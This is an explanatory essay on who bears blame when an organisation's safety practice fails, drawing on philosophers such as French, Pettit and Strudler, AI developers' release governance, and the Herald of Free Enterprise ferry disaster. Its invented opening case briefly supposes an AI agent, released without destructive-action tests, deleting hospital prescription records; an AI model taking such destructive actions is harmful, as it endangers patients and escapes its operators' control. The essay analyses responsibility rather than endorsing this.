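# Who is to blame when an organisation's safety practice fails: the company, its managers or its board

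## What an organisation's intent is, and why it matters for blame

Blame for a company's failure can fall on the company itself, its senior managers, its board (the directors who oversee the executives and owe legal duties to the company) or the junior staff who did the work. Where it should fall depends partly on whether a company can have an intent distinct from that of its leaders. An organisation's intent is the aim that an observer can ascribe to it from its adopted decisions, policies and settled practice, whatever any one member wants. Managers' intent is what particular senior executives personally aim at, know, or accept as a risk. AI developers are good examples for studying the difference because several of them publish rules about when they will hold back a system, and outsiders can compare those rules with what the companies then did.

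Suppose an AI developer has a written rule that no model is released until the safety team has finished its tests, which take six weeks. An executive wants to launch before a competitor does, and sets a release date three weeks away. By then the safety team has run only half the tests, and the test for destructive actions isn't among them. The product team releases the model anyway. A month later, a software agent running on the model deletes prescription records at a hospital, and a patient misses a dose and nearly dies.

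People who hear this story might say that the company meant to take the risk, that the executive meant to, or that the board allowed it. Each claim needs different evidence. For the company, the evidence is what it adopted and what it habitually did. The written rule counts in its favour, but if the last four releases also went out with tests unfinished, and nobody objected or changed the schedule, that suggests the company didn't intend to follow the rule. The claim about the executive depends on whether anyone told her that the tests take six weeks, and what she replied. For the board, the evidence is in minutes and briefing papers. It doesn't have to show that any director wanted the risk, since a board can allow something by never asking about it.

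The answers can easily differ. An executive who joined last month and inherited a schedule that everyone treated as normal may have meant nothing by it, even though the company had in effect been choosing speed over testing for years. If instead she forged the test results and fooled everyone else, she meant to take the risk, and it would be odd to say that the company did. (Philosophers dispute whether a company can literally mean anything at all.)

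### Responsibility and degrees of fault

The ethicist Michael Skerker (2013), in *Seeking a Variable Standard of Individual Moral Responsibility in Organizations*, separates causal responsibility, which is involvement in the events that led to an outcome, from culpability. To decide whether a person who is causally responsible is also culpable, he asks whether they could have refrained, whether they intended the outcome, and whether they knew it was likely. The engineer who pressed the release button is causally responsible for the hospital's loss. But if her manager had told her that the tests were complete, she didn't know the loss was likely, and she is probably not to blame.

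Blameworthiness, or fault that warrants moral blame, doesn't depend on the size of the harm either. *Collective Moral Responsibility*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells a case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg in which many people drive home drunk and only one of them hits somebody. That driver alone is guilty of the injury, but it does not follow that he is more at fault than the others. A rival developer that skipped the same tests and had better luck is like the drunk drivers who got home safely.

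Legal liability, which means that the law can make someone pay or punish them, can arise without personal fault. Parents, for example, can have to pay for damage that their young children did, and our developer might owe the hospital compensation even if nobody at the developer had behaved badly. Courts have their own rules for attributing a guilty mind to a company, but those rules don't settle the moral question.

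Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a frank account of the hospital incident would make the developer transparent, but the developer would be accountable only if a regulator, court or board could question it and act on the answers.

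Fault comes in degrees, and it helps to ask in each case whether the fault concerns the injury, the risk of injury, or the skipped tests.

- Intention is aiming at something, as an end or as a means to one. Nobody in the story aimed at the injury. The executive may well have intended to cut the tests short, if that was her way of beating the competitor.
- Knowledge, as a grade of fault, is awareness that something is practically certain to follow. If she had read the six-week estimate, she knew that her date would break the rule, even if she regretted it.
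- Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk. If she knew that untested agents sometimes destroy data, and shipped one anyway to gain three weeks, she was reckless. This is usually what people have in mind when they say that someone "meant to take the risk".
- Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person or organisation would take, with or without awareness of the risk. An executive who set the date without asking how long testing takes was negligent at least.

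The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that ignorance excuses an official only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable cannot plead ignorance, even if she did not foresee which subordinate would skip which step. Thompson gives the example of a workplace with strong incentives to finish as fast as possible, much like our developer's.

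Negligence is also the easiest grade of fault to attribute to a company itself, because it is judged by comparing conduct with a standard and requires no finding about anyone's state of mind. Intention and recklessness are harder to attribute because they seem to require that the company itself aimed at something or was aware of something.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) called the underlying difficulty the problem of many hands, meaning that so many people contribute to an outcome that no one of them seems responsible for it. He was writing about government, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He thought that the two usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole group, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's act was a cause of the outcome and whether the official acted freely and knowingly, and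 then to examine the excuses one at a time.

Some of the excuses are weak. The product manager might plead that if she hadn't shipped the model, somebody else would have. That may be true, since people in large organisations are often replaceable. But Thompson points out that if this excuse works for her, it also works for her replacement, and for the next one, until nobody is responsible. He instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been available. "I had no choice" is not much stronger. It usually means that someone else set the options, and the investigator can still ask which options remained, such as a smaller release or a written objection.

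Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. The injury at the hospital has dozens of contributors, but the decision to release before the destructive-action test may have two or three.

Philosophers disagree about whether each person's share of responsibility shrinks as the number of contributors grows. Feinberg and others divide responsibility according to contribution, so that leaders bear more than reluctant followers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman disagrees. In his example, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, and it would be strange if each could become less responsible by recruiting more people to push. He seems right that responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be split among contributors. His example is less helpful for a company, where contributors do quite different things and some don't know about the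 danger.

Thompson concedes that even the combined faults of everyone involved may look small beside the harm. He proposes looking for the remaining responsibility in the organisation's design, and asking who had the knowledge and power to change a defective structure and failed to do so. At our developer, that would mean asking who let people who never spoke to each other set release dates and testing times.

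He doubts, though, that it matters whether the organisation counts as a moral agent, since a state can fine or condemn it either way. That seems correct about fines, but the state still has to decide how large a fine should be, and to condemn a company it has to say what the company did wrong. Running a company so that it routinely skips its own tests is worse than having one manager who skipped them once. The remedies differ too, since dismissing the executive does little about a practice that was there before she arrived.

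Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, describes four ways of allocating responsibility when many people are involved. He had public agencies in mind, but the models also apply fairly well to companies.

Corporate accountability penalises the organisation as a single body, so nobody has to work out who did what. But the penalty affects innocent and guilty members alike, and the organisation may learn little from it because it tends to put its other objectives ahead of outside norms.

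Under hierarchical accountability ("one for all"), the person at the top answers for everything, so outsiders know at once whom to hold to account. But information has a long way to travel to the top and arrives late or incomplete, and Bovens notes that parliaments tend to hold ministers answerable only for what they personally knew. A chief executive can likewise plead that she did not know. Or, as Thompson complains, she can announce that she takes full responsibility and then suffer no consequences.

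Collective accountability ("all for one") lets an investigator hold any member answerable for the whole. This is crude because it treats the executive who chose the release date and the person who formatted the release notes as equally answerable. Bovens allows that it may suit small collegiate bodies, and a board is arguably one, but even there it is unclear whether an outvoted director shares responsibility. The philosopher Seumas Miller holds that she does, because by taking part in the vote she committed herself to abide by the outcome. Skerker replies that she wanted the other policy, and that abiding by a fair vote is a duty, which it is ordinarily not wrong to perform. He makes an exception for outcomes so terrible that they override the duty, so a director outvoted on a dangerous release would have to decide whether the exception applies.

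Individual accountability ("each for himself") means judging each person on their own part. It seems the fairest of the four, and Bovens, in *The Quest for Responsibility*, calls it the most promising, provided that individuals have the chance to behave responsibly. Hierarchy and the pressure to conform often limit that chance, so he also wants whistle-blowing provisions.

### How an AI developer is organised

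Large AI developers tend to be organised similarly. Research teams train the models, and product teams turn them into something customers can use, usually with a launch date to meet. Safety teams test for dangerous abilities and behaviour and build safeguards. Security teams protect the company's systems from intruders and, lately, from the models. Executives settle disputes among these teams, and the board oversees the executives. Many developers also publish a safety framework, which sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must have in place before it goes ahead. A company's decision structure consists of the roles, procedures and policies that turn individual acts into the company's decisions.

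Under the *Preparedness Framework* of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The group can advise deploying, evaluating further or strengthening protections, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to leadership.

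The board committee is further removed from the company's safety work. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* made it an independent committee, chaired by the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, and said that company leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. In those briefings, at least, directors learn about the risks from the people they are supposed to check. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It also says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, and "may" leaves someone a good deal of discretion over what is escalated.

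"The safety team" is often several teams. When the board committee began work in May 2024, OpenAI had separate heads of preparedness (the assessment of severe risks), safety systems, alignment science and security. Other staff, whom OpenAI (2025) calls platform safety teams, write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, and take enforcement action. By August 2026 the leaders for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks reported to one head of safety, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

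Some of these teams can stop an activity themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a procedure in which safety, security and research teams must pause an activity after an alert about a likely violation of critical security boundaries, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule makes it much easier to say afterwards who should have acted.

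### Five questions for each case

The cases that follow range from a ferry to a chatbot, and comparing them requires asking the same questions of each. The five questions used here were written for this reference and do not come from any statute or single author.

1. What did the adopted rules and decisions say? At the invented developer the rule said to wait. The release date was a decision too, and it contradicted the rule.
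2. What aim did the settled practice serve? Four earlier releases with unfinished tests would suggest that the company was aiming at speed, whatever its documents said.
3. What did senior managers know and decide? This is where an email about the six-week estimate would matter most.
4. What did the board know, and what should it have asked? The second half is there because a board that knew nothing may be at fault for exactly that.
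5. Who had the authority to stop the activity and did not use it? The executive could have moved the date, and the board could have told her to.

A manager may have less authority in practice than on paper. If the written rule lets the head of safety refuse her approval, she looks like an obvious person to blame. But if her predecessor lost his job for refusing, she had much less freedom to refuse than the rule gave her, and some of the blame moves to whoever dismissed him.

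## How a company can intend what none of its managers intends

When people say that a company meant to take a risk, they may only mean that the people running it did. In that case, an investigator who had questioned every executive would have nothing left to find out about the company's intent. Since the late 1970s, several philosophers have argued that an organisation's intent can differ from that of every one of its managers, and others have disputed this for just as long.

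Joel Feinberg distinguished several ways a group can be liable. Some groups are liable because their members are at fault, and some are liable although many members are not. He also allowed for a fault that is "collective but nondistributive", meaning that it belongs to the group and doesn't pass down to the members. This idea matters most for a company whose managers all have decent excuses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has caused much more debate than the others on Feinberg's list.

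### French's decision structure

Peter French tried to show how a company could have a reason of its own in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (*American Philosophical Quarterly*, 1979). His explanation rests on what he called the corporate internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which shows what posts exist and who reports to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Some of these rules are about procedure, such as which committee must vote. Others also require the decision to carry out a policy the company has already settled on, such as making a profit. French later devoted a chapter to these structures in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984).

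French's example is Gulf Oil joining a cartel of uranium producers. Suppose that three executives vote to join. One hopes for a promotion, another wants to please the chairman, and the third has taken a bribe. They have the authority to make the decision and follow the company's procedure, and joining fits its policy of seeking profit. French would say that Gulf Oil joined to make money, even though none of the three voted for that reason.

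French's account also separates acts of the company from acts of people who merely work there, such as an executive who forges test results. But if it counts only written policy, a company can too easily disown what it does. A developer that habitually breaks its own testing rule would never, as a company, have released an untested model. To avoid this result, the account needs to count settled practice as policy.

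A structure on paper also proves very little. In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Alan Strudler (2023) imagines drawing up an organisation chart that lists himself, the reader and Boris Johnson, and a policy that lets him commit crimes, and then painting graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. Obviously no organisation painted it. The chart needs some authority over the people it lists, and French doesn't really explain where that authority comes from.

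A further problem with the Gulf Oil case is that the three executives all know the official reason and would presumably give it if a reporter asked. A sceptic can say that this reason is just a story they tell in public, and that the promotion, the chairman and the bribe really explain the decision. To answer this, it would help to have a case in which everyone is sincere and the group's aim still differs from each member's.

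### Three employees and a safety device

In an example from Philip Pettit, three employees who own their company together must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree beforehand that the decision depends on whether the danger is serious, whether the guard would work, and whether each of them could bear the loss of pay. Each employee will favour the sacrifice if they think all three are true, and otherwise oppose it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the votes as follows.

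| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable cost? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee is consistent. Employee 1 thinks the guard won't work, Employee 2 sees no serious danger, and Employee 3 can't spare the money, so all three vote against giving up the pay rise to pay for it. But if they vote on each reason separately, the group accepts all three reasons by two to one, and by its agreed standard it should give up the pay rise.

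Suppose they had agreed to decide by the reasons, perhaps because they have to explain their safety spending to an inspector. The group then buys the guard. It makes sense to call buying the guard the group's aim, since the employees will now act as people with that aim would. They will order the guard, go without the money, and send the guard back if it arrives broken. If the inspector asks why they bought it, the answer is that the danger is serious, the guard works and the cost is bearable, although none of the three employees believes all of that.

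(The puzzle originally comes from law. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that a court of three judges can find by majority that there was a valid contract, and by majority that the defendant's conduct was a breach of it, while only one judge thinks the defendant liable.)

Each employee did intend to go along with whatever the method produced, which explains why they cooperate. But that intention was equally compatible with refusing to buy the guard, so it can't be the source of the company's particular aim.

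In the example, the same twelve votes lead to a purchase or a refusal depending on how they are counted, and the group could also have kept its unanimous "no" and revised one of the reasons. So even a complete survey of the members' opinions doesn't reveal what the organisation intended. An investigator needs to know which method the group had adopted, and when. If someone chose the method after seeing how the votes would fall, the outcome looks much more like that person's doing.

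### Why a better voting rule doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that replacing simple majority voting with a cleverer rule wouldn't avoid the problem. They ask for a rule that turns the members' judgments into a rational set of judgments for the group. "Rational" here means that the group reaches a verdict on every question, never accepts both a claim and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted. They also put three conditions on the rule.

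- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of views, provided that each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: the rule gives everyone's judgment the same weight, so that exchanging two people's views changes nothing.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all claims alike, so that two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict.

When a group of two or more people has to judge at least two independent claims and also whether both are true, no rule meets all three conditions and always gives the group a rational set of judgments.

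Suppose that, in a group of three, Ana accepts both P and Q, Ben accepts only P, and Cleo accepts only Q. Then P, Q, and the claim that P and Q are not both true each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, the group's verdict can depend only on the number of supporters, so the group must accept all three claims or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it must accept that P and Q are both true, because it needs a verdict and hasn't accepted that they are not both true. But this implies P, which the group has declined to accept.

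Groups do manage in practice, but with drawbacks. Members might talk until their disagreements line up along a single scale. With an odd number of members, majority voting then reproduces the views of the person in the middle. They could also require a very large majority. With four questions, List and Pettit's threshold is more than three quarters, so a group of three must be unanimous. The three employees would then agree not to give up the pay rise, but would have no collective view about why. Large majorities often leave so many questions open that the group can't act.

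Or they can settle some questions first, as Pettit's employees did, and let those answers determine the rest. List and Pettit admit that nothing makes certain questions the right ones to settle first, since one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion. Whoever writes the agenda therefore partly decides which questions come first.

The theorem, which is about judgments, shows that a group can't always stay coherent by simply tallying its members' views. To stay coherent, a group will sometimes have to overrule its members on some question, or else give certain members or questions special weight. This doesn't show that a group has a mind. Pettit concludes that such a group is an agent in its own right, distinct from its members. The sceptics mostly accept the theorem but reject this conclusion.

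### When a group deserves blame

Having an aim isn't enough to make an agent blameworthy. Pettit's example of a very simple agent is a small robot that moves around a table setting fallen cylinders upright. It has something like a goal and something like beliefs about where the cylinders are, but nobody would resent it for knocking one off the edge.

Philip Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated* (*Ethics*, 2007) gives three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice. The agent must be autonomous and face a choice between options that differ morally. It must have the understanding and the access to evidence needed to judge which option is better. And it must have enough control to act on that judgment. Pettit thinks a well-organised group can meet all three.

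A company that is deciding whether to release a risky product faces a moral choice. It can make moral judgments the way it makes other judgments, because its members can put a question such as "would this be fair to the customers?" on the agenda and decide it. Getting the evidence may be harder, because if a safety team's findings never leave the team, it is unclear whether the company has access to them. But a company's own bad reporting lines shouldn't excuse it. The rule that Thompson applied to officials, that negligent ignorance doesn't excuse, seems right for companies too.

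Control is the difficult condition, because whatever a company does, some person does it, and if that person controls her own actions, it is unclear what is left for the company to control. Pettit answers with the analogy of a sealed flask of boiling water. The flask cracks when one molecule hits a weak spot, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would, and in that sense it also accounts for the crack. Similarly, a company can arrange its posts and incentives so that somebody will perform the act, whoever is on shift. This seems plausible for settled practice, where staff are replaceable, but less convincing for a single unusual decision, which a different person in the job might well have refused to make.

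Pettit also argues that if only individuals are blamed, the total blame they deserve may fall well short of what seems called for, because each member of an organisation may have a partial excuse, such as reasonable ignorance, pressure from above or a very small role. The literature's usual example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster. Pettit adds that if only individuals could be responsible, people would have an incentive to set up an organisation to do something harmful and profitable while making sure that none of them was fully to blame.

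An individualist can reply that sometimes nobody is to blame, and this is partly right. Feinberg's example of the drunk drivers shows that the size of a harm doesn't determine the amount of fault, so a terrible accident with only minor individual faults behind it doesn't by itself show a shortfall. To show one, Pettit has to identify a serious fault in how the organisation made its decisions, one greater than the fault in any individual's conduct. An inquiry might find such a fault if, for instance, each department had carefully checked its own part of a system but the company had no procedure for checking the whole.

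He also has a more practical reason for blaming groups that don't yet fully deserve it. Parents may tell their teenage son that they will hold him responsible for any damage his friends do at a party, even though they doubt he can control them, because treating him as responsible helps him become responsible. Blaming a badly organised company might have the same effect. That is a reason to hold the company responsible, but it isn't evidence that the company was at fault.

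### Can a company act, or aim at anything?

The bluntest objection is that companies don't do anything. Manuel Velasquez made it in 1983, in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*. In his view, responsibility for an act belongs to whoever originated it, by forming the plan and carrying it out through bodily movements under their direct control. Because a company has no body, he concludes that only the people who carried out the act are responsible for it.

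It isn't obvious that originating an act requires a body. A homeowner who pays an arsonist is responsible for the fire, although the arsonist lit the match. Velasquez can answer that she had to use her own hands or voice to hire him, whereas a company has to use somebody else's. That is a real difference, but when he summarised his argument he set aside acts that come about through negligence and omissions. Most failures of safety practice are of this kind, and an omission such as a missed test requires no bodily movement from anyone.

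A related worry is that a company is only a puppet and so lacks anything like free will. In *The Free Will of Corporations* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2014), Kendy Hess replies that a company can act from its own commitments and adjust its conduct in response to reasons, even though its members carry out its every movement. On her account, this is the kind of freedom that responsibility requires. Stephanie Collins and Niels de Haan examine where those commitments come from. Many philosophers think that a person isn't responsible for acting on values that someone else implanted by manipulation. Yet founders and managers implant a company's values all the time, and people readily blame companies. Collins and de Haan argue that we must revise our judgments about companies, the rule about implanted values, or the way philosophers have formulated that rule. Their argument doesn't refute the puppet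 objection, but it does mean that a sceptic can't assume that the rule for individuals applies to companies unchanged.

The other objection grants that companies behave in regular ways but denies that they aim at anything. Michael Keeley argued in the *Journal of Value Inquiry* in 1981 that a structure like French's explains how an organisation comes to behave as it does, but that behaving is not the same as intending. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, adds that people who attribute intentions to companies confuse real intentions with "as-if" ones. For example, people say that a thermostat wants to keep a room warm, but they don't think it should feel guilty if the room is cold.

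Keeley is right that a regular effect needn't be an aim. A factory may pollute a river every day without anyone wanting a dirty river. One test is what the organisation does when something gets in the way. If the pollution stopped by accident, the factory would do nothing to bring it back, so the pollution wasn't an aim. If an AI developer cuts its safety tests whenever they run late and keeps the launch date, then the launch date is functioning as an aim. An investigator can check this in the company's records without settling what a mind is. This is a fairly thin kind of intent, which a thermostat has too. Whether the company also deserves blame depends on whether it meets Pettit's conditions about judgment and control, which no thermostat meets.

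Velasquez also thinks that the case for companies as separate agents contains an elementary mistake connected with the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of each of its parts. A choir can be loud although no singer is, but it doesn't follow that there is an extra, louder singer. Similarly, one might say that the three employees bought the guard together and that there is no fourth party who wanted it. This seems right about the number of parties, but it matters less for blame than it might appear, because the claim about nondistributive fault requires only that the three together have a fault that none of them has alone.

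### Can the blame always be passed on to people?

Patricia Werhane and French both held that a company's responsibility sometimes can't be redistributed to individuals, even in principle. Garrett (1989), writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, rejected this view, arguing that any blame a company bears can be traced back to individuals. He saw that the idea is attractive because it gives critics of business a legitimate target for their anger and lets defenders of business keep insisting that the managers are innocent.

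This works rather well for the three employees. Suppose the guard turns out to be dangerous. All three had seen the table, knew that none of them wanted the purchase, and could have stopped to ask what was going on, so each seems to be at fault for not doing so. In a large company, though, the members never see the table. The blame then has to fall on whoever designed the procedure, who may have left years ago after designing it sensibly for a much smaller company. Garrett might say that she is still to blame, or that her successors are to blame for not reviewing her work. Sometimes that will be true, but it can't be assumed in advance, and an investigator who is sure that there is always a guilty person may end up overstating someone's small mistake.

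Strudler is willing to suppose that groups can be agents and that Pettit's voting argument succeeds, but he denies that any large corporation is such an agent. He once co-wrote an article with William Laufer which held that managers' acts can be the company's own. He has since renounced it, though he reports that he hasn't persuaded Laufer.

His main example is Volkswagen, whose engineers, directed by managers, fitted diesel cars with devices that detected emissions tests and made the engine appear cleaner than it was. If the agent that did this was just the managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them. But if it was everyone who works at Volkswagen, it includes the people who install windscreens and serve lunch, who had no say in the fraud and couldn't have known about it. He compares these workers to the enslaved crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates agree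 to go south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. It would be odd to say that everyone on board turned the ship.

Pettit answers that ordinary employees commit themselves to stand behind what the company's leaders decide. Strudler finds this hard to believe. A Volkswagen electrician accepts orders about wiring, but she hasn't promised to back the choice of tyre supplier, let alone a crime, and she would gain nothing by promising. Michael Bratman suggests a weaker bond, in which employees needn't endorse the company's aims so long as they act on reasons that the rule-makers give them and cooperate with the rules at least minimally. Strudler replies with the example of Gustav, an arborist whom Volkswagen dismisses and then hires back as a contractor to trim the same trees. Gustav follows the company's rules and takes its money as much as before. If he is no longer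 part of the corporate agent, it's hard to see why a windscreen fitter on the staff is.

These are good points against the idea that employees authorise what their company does, but a company may not need their authorisation to be an agent. A windscreen fitter can belong to Volkswagen without belonging to the group that cheated, and blaming Volkswagen needn't mean blaming her.

The charge of redundancy doesn't quite succeed either. Strudler concedes that a group of managers can adopt an aim that none of them holds, so blaming the group isn't the same as blaming each manager. The remaining dispute is whether that group counts as the company. This matters because convicting Volkswagen condemns the whole company, and its shareholders bear the fine. Strudler would make companies pay without convicting them. He argues that shareholders accept the risk of paying for managers' wrongs when they invest,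 so a court can draw on company funds without declaring the company guilty. But suppose a company replaces all its managers and the dangerous practice continues. Strudler would have to wait until the new managers had done something wrong themselves, though it seems natural to say that the company is still doing the same thing.

### Companies run by command

The employees in Pettit's example own their company and vote on everything, but hardly any large company works like that. Strudler, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, describes the typical corporation as an authoritarian institution that doesn't consult most of its staff or inform them about important decisions.

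One way out of List and Pettit's theorem is to drop anonymity and let a single person's judgments count as the group's. The group is then as coherent as that person and believes exactly what she believes. So if a chief executive really decides everything herself, the voting argument gives no reason to look for an organisation's intent apart from hers. List and Pettit note that company directors have some of this authority, since they are implicitly expected to keep the company from contradicting itself. But the authority has limits, and even in a commercial company the shareholders may revolt.

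Boards and committees do vote, so the table can apply to them directly. A gap can also open without any voting, when a company divides a decision among departments. Imagine a developer whose procedure releases a model if the safety team finds no severe abilities, the security team finds the servers well protected, and the product team finds the customers ready. Each head of team answers her own question honestly with a yes. But the head of safety privately doubts that the customers are ready, the head of security distrusts the safety tests, and the head of product worries about the servers. Asked about the release as a whole, all three would have said no. Nobody asks them, and an executive signs the form because the boxes are ticked. (Departments may also want opposite things, as the safety engineers and the managers did before the *Challenger* launch.)

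In that story, much depends on what the executive knew. If the three heads of team had told her about their doubts, she took the risk knowingly and the decision was hers. If the doubts had no way to reach her, the aim came from the procedure, and neither she nor the heads of team had formed it themselves.

Decisions made at different times can have a similar effect. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it turns to the rest of the budget in September, those promises push it towards cuts that its members may never have wanted. A company's earlier commitments can constrain it in the same way, even after its chief executive changes. Suppose that one executive promises customers a release every quarter, and her successor adds a six-week test without hiring more testers. A third executive inherits both commitments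 and can't meet both. If she lets the testing lapse, that choice is partly hers, but her predecessors created the conflict.

So a voting model fits only parts of a company run by command. It fits poorly where one person both knows the facts and makes the decision, and it fits better the more the company divides questions among different people or relies on answers it has inherited.

### What individuals still answer for

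The argument for blaming a company does not excuse its managers. Some people dislike the idea because they suspect that managers will hide behind it, and managers may try. But Pettit himself insists that people who carry out a group's decision remain answerable for doing so, since they could usually have refused. In the release story, the engineer who deploys the model is in that position. If she has heard about the doubts and could have raised them, "the procedure approved it" is a poor excuse.

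Whoever designed the procedure can be at fault in another way. A form that collects separate answers from departments but has no question about the release as a whole is obviously weak, and the person who wrote it should have noticed. If she noticed but left it unchanged because a fuller review would have taken longer, her fault is closer to recklessness than to negligence.

Steering the procedure is usually worse than either. An executive who knows that the head of product has doubts about security might word the form so that it asks her only about customers. The executive has used the procedure to get the answer they wanted, and the organisation's intent is largely the executive's. An investigator who finds that somebody rewrote the questions shortly before a contested release should ask who did it and what they knew.

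The heads of team are the least to blame. They answered honestly, and if each could not have known that the other two also had doubts, there may be little to blame them for. But each kept a worry about the release to herself, and how far that counts against her depends on whether the company gave her anyone to tell.

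## The Herald of Free Enterprise: courts look for a guilty senior mind

Philosophers who agree with Pettit that a company can deserve more blame than its members combined often cite the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. On 6 March 1987 the car ferry left Zeebrugge, Belgium, for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck, and the ferry capsized minutes after leaving the harbour. According to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, 193 people died, though the official report published that year confirmed only 188 deaths. The judge who wrote that report blamed the whole company, from the directors down. Three years later another judge told a jury there was no evidence on which it could convict the company of manslaughter.

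### How the ferry sailed with her doors open

The assistant bosun, a junior seaman, was supposed to close the doors, but he had fallen asleep in his cabin and missed the call to stations. The bosun, his superior, was on the vehicle deck until the last car was aboard, but left the doors open because he had never thought closing them was part of his job. The chief officer had a duty to make sure they were closed. He took this to mean making sure the assistant bosun was at the controls, according to *Legislating the Criminal Code* (1996), a report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The chief officer then went to the bridge, where he was also supposed to be at departure. Waiting for the doors to close would have taken less than three minutes, but loading officers always felt under pressure to leave at once.

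The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge. Under the company's standing orders, which didn't mention the doors, he was to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem. A crewman who was asleep made no report, so the captain had no warning. The ship was also low at the bow, because the crew had filled ballast tanks there so that the loading ramp could reach the upper deck.

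In 1983 a sister ship, the *Pride of Free Enterprise*, had left Dover with her bow and stern doors open after her assistant bosun also fell asleep. Managers received reports of several such incidents and did nothing about them.

In June 1985 a captain of the *Pride* wrote to the managers ashore that nothing on the bridge showed whether the bow and stern doors were closed, and suggested adding warning lights to an existing panel. The chief marine superintendent passed the memo round for comment. One manager asked whether the bridge needed an indicator to show that the man on the doors was "awake and sober". Another wrote, "Nice but don't we already pay someone!" When the subject came up again in 1986, a manager replied that he saw no need to monitor the stern door from the bridge, since the seaman closing it would be there watching it. The company fitted lights to its other ships within days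 of the disaster.

Managers had taken more interest in departure times. In August 1986 the operations manager at Zeebrugge told his staff that he wanted ships to leave 15 minutes early and that they should pressure the first officer if he was too slow.

Mr Justice Sheen, who conducted the official inquiry, found the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun at fault, and suspended the certificates of the first two. But he thought the "underlying or cardinal faults" lay higher up. The directors had never asked what orders would keep their ships safe, and one of them told him that no director was solely responsible for safety. Sheen held that everyone in management, from the board to the junior superintendents, shared responsibility for the failure, and that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

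### Why the manslaughter case collapsed

An inquest jury returned 187 verdicts of unlawful killing, and in 1989 prosecutors brought manslaughter charges against seven individuals and the company, by then called P&O European Ferries. No English court had convicted a company of manslaughter before. P&O's lawyers argued that a company could not commit the crime, because the old legal texts defined homicide as a killing by a human being. The trial judge, Mr Justice Turner, disagreed. He thought the definition was probably meant to distinguish killings by people from deaths caused by animals and objects, and that a company could be guilty if its controlling mind was guilty.

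A guilty mind was hard to find because, under the identification rule, a company has one only if someone senior enough to count as the company does. In 1957, Lord Denning compared a company to a human body, in which directors and managers are the brain and other staff are the hands. The leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass*, decided by the House of Lords (then Britain's highest court) in 1971. A Tesco supermarket had charged more for washing powder than its posters advertised, because the branch manager had failed to supervise an assistant. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and "another person" was at fault. The judges accepted that the branch manager was another person, since a company with hundreds of shops could not reasonably be treated as the same person as each shop's manager.

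The judges disagreed about who does count. Lord Reid named the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. Viscount Dilhorne limited it to people in actual control of operations who weren't under anyone else's orders. The Law Commission observes that very few people in a company fit that description.

To convict the ferry company, the prosecutors had to show that somebody at this level was personally guilty of manslaughter. Turner found too little evidence against any of the five most senior people on trial, so the cases against them and the company failed. The prosecutors then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*.

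Turner also refused to add several people's faults together, an approach lawyers call aggregation. It would have let a jury combine the failure to give orders about the doors, the dismissal of the warning light and the neglect of earlier incidents, and find the company grossly at fault even if no one person's fault was gross. Lord Justice Bingham had taken a view similar to Turner's in an earlier case about the same disaster, saying that evidence against one defendant can't strengthen the case against another. That is plainly right about two people, since one person's carelessness doesn't make another more careless, but it is less convincing about a company, because those failures were all part of how one company ran its ships.

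Aggregation might not have saved the prosecution, though. The law then required prosecutors to prove that the risk of sailing with open doors and capsizing was "obvious", meaning that it would have occurred to a prudent person in the same line of work. Captains who had worked for the company testified that it had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described the precautions they took on their own ships, but none said that P&O's system created an obvious danger. Turner told the court that the risk "was not obvious to any of these people until it happened to them".

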